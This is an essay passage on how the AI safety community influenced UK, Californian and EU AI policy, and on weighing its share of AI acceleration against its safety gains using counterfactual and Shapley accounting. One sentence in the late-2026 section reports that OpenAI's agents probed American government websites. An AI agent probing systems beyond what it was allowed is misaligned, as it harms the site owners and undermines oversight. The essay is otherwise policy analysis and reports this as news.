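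The community's influence on an existing taskforce is clearer. In April 2023, the government promised it £100 million, partly to build Britain's own AI capability. Hogarth became its chair in June and turned it towards safety. Computer Weekly lists recruits from Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, as well as DeepMind and Microsoft. The director, Ollie Ilott, came from Sunak's private office. According to the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), its advisers included the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Paul Christiano and senior people from national security.

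The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. techUK's *First Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* names nine partner organisations. Three (ARC Evals, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety) existed mainly to reduce catastrophic risk. The others included the think tank RAND and the security firm Trail of Bits. A year after the summit, the institute had more than 30 technical researchers. The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, named Geoffrey Irving as a research director and the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, as an adviser.

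Officials gave practical reasons for the work. The Frontier AI Taskforce wanted a neutral body to run tests, so that companies would not be "marking their own homework". Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, said the summit concentrated on the most advanced models because nobody had studied them enough. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch disagreed. Its *AI Safety Summit* pointed out that many well-funded organisations already worked on catastrophic risk, often with ties to technology companies, and that the summit gave them more attention and power. This criticism also supports the view that the safety community's earlier work helped lead to the summit.

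Byline Times (2023) warned that private interests could have undue influence on the taskforce, and noted that some members were effective altruists. The government denied that effective altruism was steering its policy. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who belongs to the movement, said groups like his had lobbied the government for years. He wasn't sure they had got better at it, but he thought the world had got worse. If he is right, ministers started listening in 2023 because circumstances had changed, and they listened to these groups because of the earlier lobbying.

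Without the safety community, Britain would probably still have held an international AI meeting, because Sunak wanted the country to lead in AI. The meeting might have given more attention to present harms such as bias and fraud, which the White House emphasised. The intelligence agencies would still have had good reason to test whether AI helps people hack computers or make weapons, but tests for loss of control seem less likely without the safety community. The actual summit produced a declaration by 28 countries, and within about six months the AI Safety Institute reported that it was testing models before release.

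### From SB 1047 to SB 53

In 2024, California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill to make developers of the most expensive AI models guard against mass casualties and similar disasters. He got the idea partly from gatherings where researchers, entrepreneurs and activists discussed AI, according to a New York Times report quoted in *SB 1047*, a supporter's account on the blog Astral Codex Ten. *The Conflict of Interest at the Heart of CA's AI Bill*, a hostile Pirate Wires article, reports that the Center for AI Safety set up its lobbying arm partly because Wiener had contacted it, and that the center had received about $10 million from Open Philanthropy.

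People disagree about who wrote the bill. *The Past and Future of AI Safety*, an opponent's essay, claims that the center drafted it "in all but name". *In Support of SB 1047*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, credits Wiener with writing it and then revising it after talking to almost every faction. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), names three sponsors: the center's lobbying arm, the youth group Encode Justice, and the progressive group Economic Security California Action. The progressive group contributed the plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers.

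OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported it, as did Anthropic after lawmakers made changes it wanted. Fortune (2024) reports that eight members of Congress urged a veto and that the former House speaker Nancy Pelosi called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". Californians favoured it by 62% to 25% in a poll whose wording both sides had agreed on.

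Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He argued that rules for only the largest models could create a false sense of security, but agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe. The Astral Codex Ten account doubts his sincerity and points to wealthy donors who lobbied against the bill. Newsom then asked a group of experts to propose something better. One of its three leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor who had publicly opposed SB 1047. The group's June 2025 report recommended more transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, and Wiener used it to shape a narrower bill, SB 53.

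Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The table's last column is a judgement based on who asked for each provision and whether other industries have similar rules.

| Subject | SB 1047, June 2024 version | SB 53 as signed | Likely without the safety community? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Must give reasonable assurance against critical harm | Large companies publish their own plan and must follow it | Not in this form |
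| Loss of control | Developers must be able to shut a model down | Companies must explain how they assess the risk | Unlikely |
| Outside audits | Required from 2028 | None | Possibly |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Probably |
| Whistleblowers | Protects employees | Protects employees who handle safety risks, but not contractors | Probably |
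| CalCompute | Yes | Yes | Yes |

SB 53 also has lower penalties than SB 1047, with a maximum of $1 million per violation. Under SB 1047, the maker of a model that cost $100 million to develop could have paid up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. Lawmakers also removed a requirement for audits starting in 2030 to answer opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025). Business groups still objected, partly because the main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, although small developers can also build dangerous models.

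The same analysis lists 54 supporters, counting Encode's three entries as one. About 13 of them, or a quarter, exist mainly to reduce catastrophic risk. The rest include three labour organisations, privacy campaigners, and children's groups such as Common Sense Media. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* quotes a letter in which more than 20 technology and youth-safety groups argued that similar guardrails on early social media would have made children's lives safer. That argument has nothing to do with human extinction, and it probably reached politicians who were not moved by talk of extinction.

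Both the governor and the campaigners claimed credit. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) credits his expert group and blames Congress for failing to act. Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) credits Wiener and the sponsors' long campaign. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* reports, citing Encode, that Newsom's office helped shape the final amendments. These accounts are compatible, since the experts made the bill acceptable to Newsom, but he convened them only because the sponsors had put SB 1047 on his desk.

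The companies also shaped the law's content, though less obviously. In its letter of support, Anthropic said SB 53 would "formalize practices" that it and its rivals already followed. Those practices were the frontier safety frameworks, so an idea from the safety community became law partly through the companies that the law regulates.

California would have regulated AI even without the safety community. A few weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom signed a law on companion chatbots, prompted mainly by fears for children. New York followed California in regulating catastrophic risk with its RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The version the legislature passed in 2025 required incident reports within 72 hours and allowed fines of up to $30 million.

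### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 mainly to regulate particular uses of AI, such as hiring and policing. The proposal included no special duties for general-purpose models, which people can adapt to many tasks. The Future of Life Institute urged lawmakers that year to cover these models, and the member states did so in the version they agreed in December 2022. ChatGPT can't be why they did, because it came out only a week before the agreement and governments had been negotiating the text for months.

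ChatGPT helps explain why the European Parliament wanted stricter rules by June 2023. AI-ethics researchers also wanted them. In April 2023, the AI Now Institute and dozens of other signatories argued that makers of general-purpose models should not escape responsibility for bias and other harms with a legal disclaimer. Musicians, authors and publishers demanded protection for their work.

Companies lobbied for lighter rules. Time reported in 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied against treating its general-purpose systems as automatically high-risk. That November, France, Germany and Italy proposed self-regulation for such models, after lobbying by European start-ups such as Mistral. Negotiators reached a compromise in December, under which all makers of general-purpose models must document them and have a copyright policy, with some exceptions for open models. Makers of models that pose "systemic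 risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

By default, a model falls into the stricter group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. The EU can also consider other evidence, such as the model's number of users, and a scientific panel can warn about models below the EU threshold.

A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how companies can comply. Independent experts drafted it after consulting about a thousand participants. Bengio chaired one of the groups that worked on safety, and Markus Anderljung, who works on policy at the Centre for the Governance of AI, was a vice-chair. The code lists loss of control among the risks that companies must assess, along with weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed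 only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

The documentation and copyright rules would very probably exist without the safety community, because other groups with more political weight wanted them. Some testing of large models after ChatGPT also seems likely even without the community. Its clearest contribution is the part of the code about loss of control, which neither publishers nor most civil-rights groups had asked for.

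The EU has since delayed other parts of the Act. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that a July amendment postponed the rules for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028. Civil-rights groups care most about those rules, so the practical effect of those groups' 2024 success is also uncertain.

### Accidents and company chiefs in late 2026

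The voluntary White House accord of September 2026, in which six companies accepted outside review, is harder to attribute. Campaigners had tried to get mandatory audits into both California bills and failed each time, despite strong public support, so advocacy alone seems unlikely to explain the accord.

The July attack on Hugging Face is a better explanation, though it doesn't fully explain why President Trump signed the accord when he did. Axios reported that as late as mid-September, Trump was saying that a strong, smart president was the only guardrail AI needed. He signed about two weeks later. By then, Amodei and Altman had called for slower progress, and OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had probed American government websites. Any of these could have changed Trump's mind, as could the companies' wish for a voluntary agreement instead of a law. The safety community had supplied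 the idea of outside evaluators and the people able to do the evaluations, but the companies' chief executives had the access to Trump.

Axios also reported that the United States and China had agreed to a "super intelligence" dialogue and a channel for discussing AI incidents. Scientists from both countries who were worried about AI risk had been meeting unofficially since 2023, but there is no public evidence that their meetings produced the agreement. The two governments had also held their own talks on AI in Geneva in 2024, and rival powers have used hotlines since the Cold War.

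California's lawsuit against OpenAI in November shows that state officials had begun to respond to alleged past harm, which they could do without a theory about future catastrophe.

### Did the advocacy fail or backfire?

Landau-Taylor (2025) argues in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* that campaigners who wanted to slow AI have only sped it up and will do so again. He expects that if they convince the American government that AI is important, the government will develop it for military purposes. Marginal Revolution made a similar prediction in 2023.

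Events in Britain give this view some support. Intelligence officials joined the institute's advisory board, and Ilott and Leung note in *Our First Year* that it became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. But security officials had been involved from the start, and testing models for dangerous capabilities is quite different from building weapons. Landau-Taylor's critics also answered that most policy groups wanted transparency and more safety research, not a halt to AI. Those measures could help even if governments never became wiser.

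There is better evidence of a political backlash. While SB 1047 was before the legislature, Wiener admitted that he "did not appreciate how toxic the division is" (quoted in Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*). David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, later attacked a "doomer industrial complex". Open Philanthropy told Fortune (2025) that it valued technological progress and supported nonpartisan work on AI's risks. Its critics could point to the nearly $3 million it had set aside in 2022 for a fellowship that placed AI policy staff in federal agencies and Congress.

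In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI laws. That December, Trump ordered federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws. The fight over SB 1047 had probably made these opponents better organised. But some of this opposition would have appeared anyway, because companies resist costly rules whoever proposes them, and many Republicans also objected to state rules on algorithmic bias, which the safety community had not led the push for.

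The campaigners partly succeeded after the veto. According to Astral Codex Ten, some supporters of SB 1047 had warned the industry that the next bill would be much harsher. That bill, SB 53, was milder, and Meta called it a positive step. The campaigners got a law by giving up audits, shutdown requirements and large fines, so any credit given to them for SB 53 should take those losses into account.

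### Staff, drafts and the missing percentage points

We can be fairly confident that the safety community contributed specialised staff and test methods. In 2023, Britain could have hired capable machine-learning engineers from universities and technology firms, but few of them had tested models for loss of control, as ARC Evals had done with GPT-4. The community also deserves credit for helping to draft SB 1047 and the EU's safety code, although other people revised both.

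Turning these contributions into an amount of risk removed requires two more estimates. Let q be the probability that an equivalent law would have passed anyway, and R the number of percentage points by which the law lowers the risk of catastrophe. If the alternative was no law at all, then

expected risk removed by the community = (1 − q) × R

Suppose SB 53 lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. The community's contribution is 0.08 points if q is 20%, and 0.02 points if q is 80%. Records of who sponsored and opposed the bill can help narrow down q, but they are almost no help in estimating R, which could be zero.

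R might be above zero even though the leading companies had already published frameworks. Anthropic argued in its letter that without a law, competition could tempt them to cut back their safety work and disclose less. Researchers could test this by comparing what companies publish in California with what they publish where no such law applies, though most companies probably use the same policies everywhere. From January 2027, California's emergency office must publish yearly summaries of serious incidents. A low count could mean that the law works, that companies are failing to report, or that few models have yet been capable of causing such harm.

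## Are blame and credit judged by the same standard?

Anyone who weighs the good an actor did against the harm has to discount both for what would have happened anyway. If an actor gets less credit for a law that would have passed without it, it should also get less blame for AI progress that would have happened without it.

To be consistent, someone who says that AI would have come anyway must also ask whether the safety work would have happened anyway. Someone who blames the community for a share of AI progress must also credit it with a share of the safety gains, calculated in the same way and counting the same people as members.

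Defenders of the community apply a double standard if they argue that another company would have done what OpenAI did, but still credit the community with teaching chatbots to follow instructions, which companies would have done anyway for commercial reasons. Critics also apply one if they blame the community for everything else Anthropic built but give it no credit for Anthropic's filters against biological weapons.

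In the comments on *What just happened?*, one participant complained of "accounting fraud" by people who count only the good effects of speeding AI up as ones that wouldn't have happened anyway. Another replied that such accounting works in both directions, because even a lab with no commercial ambitions would have to keep up with the leaders to influence safety. That may explain why a lab has to race, but a lab that takes credit for its influence can't blame its rivals for the racing that made it possible.

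### An invented example

Suppose, as in the earlier example with chipmakers and large firms, that the community brings advanced AI forward by 6 months measured counterfactually and 10 months measured by Shapley value. Suppose also that each month of acceleration adds 0.2 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, and that the community's safety work lowers that risk by 1.5 points counterfactually and 3 points by Shapley value. These safety figures leave out the harm from AI's earlier arrival, so we can subtract that harm without counting it twice.

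| | Safety work, counterfactual: 1.5 points | Safety work, Shapley: 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration, counterfactual: 6 months, or 1.2 points | +0.3 | +1.8 |
| Acceleration, Shapley: 10 months, or 2 points | −0.5 | +1.0 |

Using the counterfactual contribution for both acceleration and safety gives a net benefit of 0.3 points, which is how much safer the world is with the community than without it. Using the Shapley value for both gives 1.0 points, which is the community's share of what everyone did together. A critic who uses the Shapley value for acceleration and the counterfactual contribution for safety gets −0.5, and a defender who does the reverse gets +1.8, but neither of these mixed figures measures anything.

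People usually mix the measures in verbal arguments rather than in calculations. A critic might blame safety researchers for helping build ChatGPT, which is a claim about their share of the work. The same critic might then dismiss the companies' safety frameworks because governments would have demanded them anyway, which is a claim about the counterfactual.

We can add counterfactual contributions to different results if both are measured against the same imagined world without the community. The linearity axiom lets us add a contributor's Shapley values only if both calculations use the same players. The 10 months come from a calculation whose players include chipmakers. Suppose the 3 points come from one with only two players, the community and governments. Either could lower the risk by 4.5 points alone, and together they lower it by 6, so each gets a share of 3.

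If chipmakers contribute nothing to safety, adding them to the second list leaves the net at +1.0. But safety researchers need models to test, and models need chips. If neither the community nor governments can reduce risk without chips, adding the chipmakers cuts the community's share to 1.25 points, and the net becomes 1.25 − 2 = −0.75.

We could instead leave chipmakers off both lists and treat chips as part of the background. The community then keeps its 3 points, but its share of the acceleration rises to 27 months, or 5.4 points, for a net of −2.4. Using the same list for both results prevents one error, but the net still depends on which list we choose. The counterfactual figure is +0.3 in all these cases, which is a good reason to prefer it for judging whether the community made the world safer.

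### Christiano's argument from fractions

In *AMA*, a 2021 online question session, someone asked Christiano to imagine that his research had turned out to be bad for the long-term future. He listed five ways this could have happened, roughly from most to least plausible, starting with crowding out better researchers and ending with hastening dangerous AI.

Elsewhere in the discussion, he explained why acceleration didn't worry him more. Even if he tried full-time to advance AI, he would be a small part of that effort, but he was a much larger part of the work people would regret missing if the field moved faster. He made an exception if alignment research doesn't help much, but in that case he would have more important reasons to stop doing it.

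Suppose 10,000 people work on AI capabilities and 400 on safety. If one safety researcher's work also advances capabilities half as much as a typical capabilities researcher's does, that person would account for 0.25% of safety progress and 0.005% of capabilities progress. The first share is 50 times the second, so the researcher would do net harm only if 1% more capabilities progress did over 50 times as much harm as 1% more safety progress did good.

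One participant replied that people who are right about AI safety probably also understand how AI will develop better than most of the field does, so they might contribute as much to progress as a much larger group. If foresight makes the researcher in the example 50 times as useful for capabilities, the two shares are equal. The participant still agreed with Christiano's overall point.

Later events support this reply, at least for some people. *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* argues that nobody would have wanted to spend hundreds of millions of dollars training a model without knowing how models improve with size. Christiano later estimated that his work had made AI progress a few tenths of a percent faster. In a field of 10,000 people, 0.3% is 30 times the average share. He probably also contributed far more than average to safety research, so his argument may still hold for him.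 It is much weaker for Amodei, who pushed to build GPT-3.

### Credit for holding back

A consistent account also has to credit people who foresee an advance and keep it to themselves. In the comments on *What just happened?*, Jan Kulveit recalled an early 2023 retreat held by ACS, a research group in Prague, where members discussed giving language models a place to write out intermediate reasoning and other ways to make them better at carrying out tasks. The group saw that these ideas would advance AI, so it published none of them and worked on theory instead. Kulveit says that people get almost no credit for such restraint, and that ACS had trouble keeping staff and raising money.

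If publishing an idea would have brought AI forward by a week, withholding it deserves credit for a week's delay. But that credit should be reduced, as usual, because other developers soon had similar ideas. ACS's silence may therefore have delayed AI very little.

Claims of restraint are also easy to invent. One commenter suggested that researchers post a hash of each dangerous idea. A hash is a short code that hides a text but can later prove that the text existed. Another commenter objected that researchers would have to do a lot of writing, and perhaps experiments, to prove that an idea they don't plan to use was any good.

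A commenter cited an interview in which Amodei said Anthropic had a usable chatbot before ChatGPT came out, but held it back for fear of accelerating the race. That delayed the public's discovery of chatbots only until OpenAI released ChatGPT. A supporter who gives Anthropic a lot of credit for that delay can't dismiss a similar amount of acceleration as trivial.

### What is a month of delay worth?

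In the invented example, the net counterfactual benefit is positive only if a month of acceleration adds less than 0.25 points of risk (1.5 ÷ 6). Christiano's guess that a year of acceleration adds less than one point implies at most about 0.08 points a month. At that rate, the net would rise from +0.3 to about +1.0. At 0.5 points a month, it would be −1.5. Two people can therefore agree on how many months the community accelerated AI and how much its safety work achieved, but disagree about whether it did more good than harm.

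Some safety researchers think their colleagues value delay too highly. *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried* argues that slowing AI has become an end in itself, and that fear of speeding it up stops people from publishing alignment research. A commenter on *What just happened?* asked what anyone would have done with the extra time if people worried about AI had avoided AI companies 15 years ago. The commenter thought Google, Facebook and academics would still have made progress, though more slowly, and the heads of the leading companies would not have been talking about extinction. The commenter also thought alignment depends heavily on how much care AI's developers take.

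At the other extreme, the 2025 essay on Anthropic's "moderate accelerationists" claims that the founders sped AI up so much that nothing else they did could compensate. Its author also thinks that keeping AGI under control is impossible. On that view, safety work has close to zero benefit, so even a small harm per month of acceleration makes the net effect negative. Conjecture calls public progress towards AGI obviously bad for anyone who puts the risk of catastrophe above 10%, but accepts that extreme circumstances might require it.

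People in the field disagree with each other as well as with the field's critics. When *Big Picture AI Safety* asked experts what mistakes the community had made, common answers included both supporting the leading AI companies and calling for an unhelpful pause.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) examines the related question of whether effort to make AI go well achieves more if advanced AI arrives soon. A forum version of the note, *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?*, suggests that a later arrival would give society longer to get used to current AI. Governments might use AI to make better decisions, and defences against biological weapons might improve. But people would also have more time to spread misinformation and build such weapons. The note only weakly favours the view that wider use would help, and it also gives reasons why the future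 might be worse if advanced AI arrives later.

A month is worth more if people use it for work they couldn't do later. One commenter on Ngo's essay argued that companies will eventually fix any problem that embarrasses them or loses them customers, so there is little benefit in solving it early. If AI arrives sooner, the main loss is years of thought about obscure problems that companies have no reason to work on. Another replied that a problem can be obvious enough for a company to work on without being obvious enough for the world to stop and wait for a solution.

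The harm from speeding up AI also depends on when it happens. *What just happened?* quotes Carl Shulman, an early writer on AI risk, who argues that a pause will do far more good later and that an early one may use up people's willingness to pause. If he is right, losing a month in 2018 did less harm than losing a month just before AI becomes dangerous would. Treating every lost month as equally harmful, as in the example, could then greatly overstate the harm from early acceleration, unless that acceleration also shortened the later period.

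### Self-serving counterfactuals

Nobody can observe what would have happened if a company had not released its product, so employees can imagine whichever version makes their work look best. In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo, who worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, calls this "extremely motivated reasoning about counterfactuals". He says people inside AI companies deceived themselves and others about why they did their work, partly because they wanted to matter and partly for the money and prestige. He includes himself, and says prestige was a large part of why he joined OpenAI.

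He uses ChatGPT as an example, and expects that its makers told themselves someone else would release such a product if they didn't. But the most likely competitors were Anthropic and DeepMind, which was developing a chatbot called Sparrow. Alignment researchers worked on chatbots at both. If each team excused itself by pointing to the other two, all three could be right that their own work made little difference, even though the community as a whole made a large one.

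Ngo also criticises Christiano's claim that ChatGPT would have done about as well without RLHF. OpenAI had reported that its reviewers preferred a small model trained with RLHF to a model more than 100 times larger, which Ngo takes to have been trained by imitation. He finds it suspicious that Christiano left this result out of his defence of RLHF. But Beth Barnes pointed out that the small model had been trained to please those same reviewers, and Ngo conceded that this could account for much of its advantage. It is fair to criticise Christiano for leaving the result out, but the omission doesn't show that his claim was wrong.

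In the comments, Sam Marks, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, asked for a more careful count of the benefits. He pointed out that current models mostly don't cause havoc and write much of their reasoning in words people can check. Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than expected, but attributed most of them to luck.

Ngo comes closest to failing the consistency test when he blames safety researchers for pushing companies towards large language models. Readable reasoning is partly a result of building AI from language models, and some researchers favoured them because they seemed safer than the alternatives. If the push sped up AI, it also brought readable reasoning sooner. If language models would have arrived at the same time anyway, the researchers deserve neither the blame nor the credit. Luck may reduce the praise they deserve for foresight, but the benefit still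 counts when adding up the effects of their work.

Ngo wants people to treat appeals to hard-to-check counterfactuals as rationalisation by default, unless the person making them has shown a lot of integrity, for example by criticising an employer. A commenter preferred to let people reason about such questions as honestly as they can, because such a strict rule would exclude too much good work. The commenter also noted that the people Ngo criticises already accepted that acceleration was bad, but thought other benefits could outweigh it. To show that they failed by their own standards, Ngo would have to weigh the harm from acceleration against those benefits, which he says he can't do reliably.

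### Do critics have the same problem?

Critics can also choose the counterfactual that suits them. They can easily imagine a world without OpenAI in which nobody builds large language models for years, and a dramatic accusation attracts more readers than a cautious estimate. *“Pessimization” is Just Ordinary Failure* argues that Ngo's theory of movements that achieve the opposite of their goals mostly describes ordinary failures. A critic who already expects good intentions to backfire may overlook simpler explanations.

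One commenter told Ngo that he too might be following incentives, since his contrarian posts had probably won him more respect than his job at OpenAI had. Kulveit added that people pay attention to Ngo partly because he worked at the companies he now criticises. Ngo accepted part of this, writing that the money and prestige he had gained at OpenAI should make readers more sceptical of him and of the strategies he recommends.

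Ngo's essay also originally accused Amodei of being unwilling to hold back even OpenAI's scaling laws paper. Commenters replied that OpenAI had withheld the paper for about six months, and one had heard that Amodei opposed publishing it at all. Ngo said he had no inside information and had inferred the claim from Amodei's position as the paper's senior author. He then retracted the claim.
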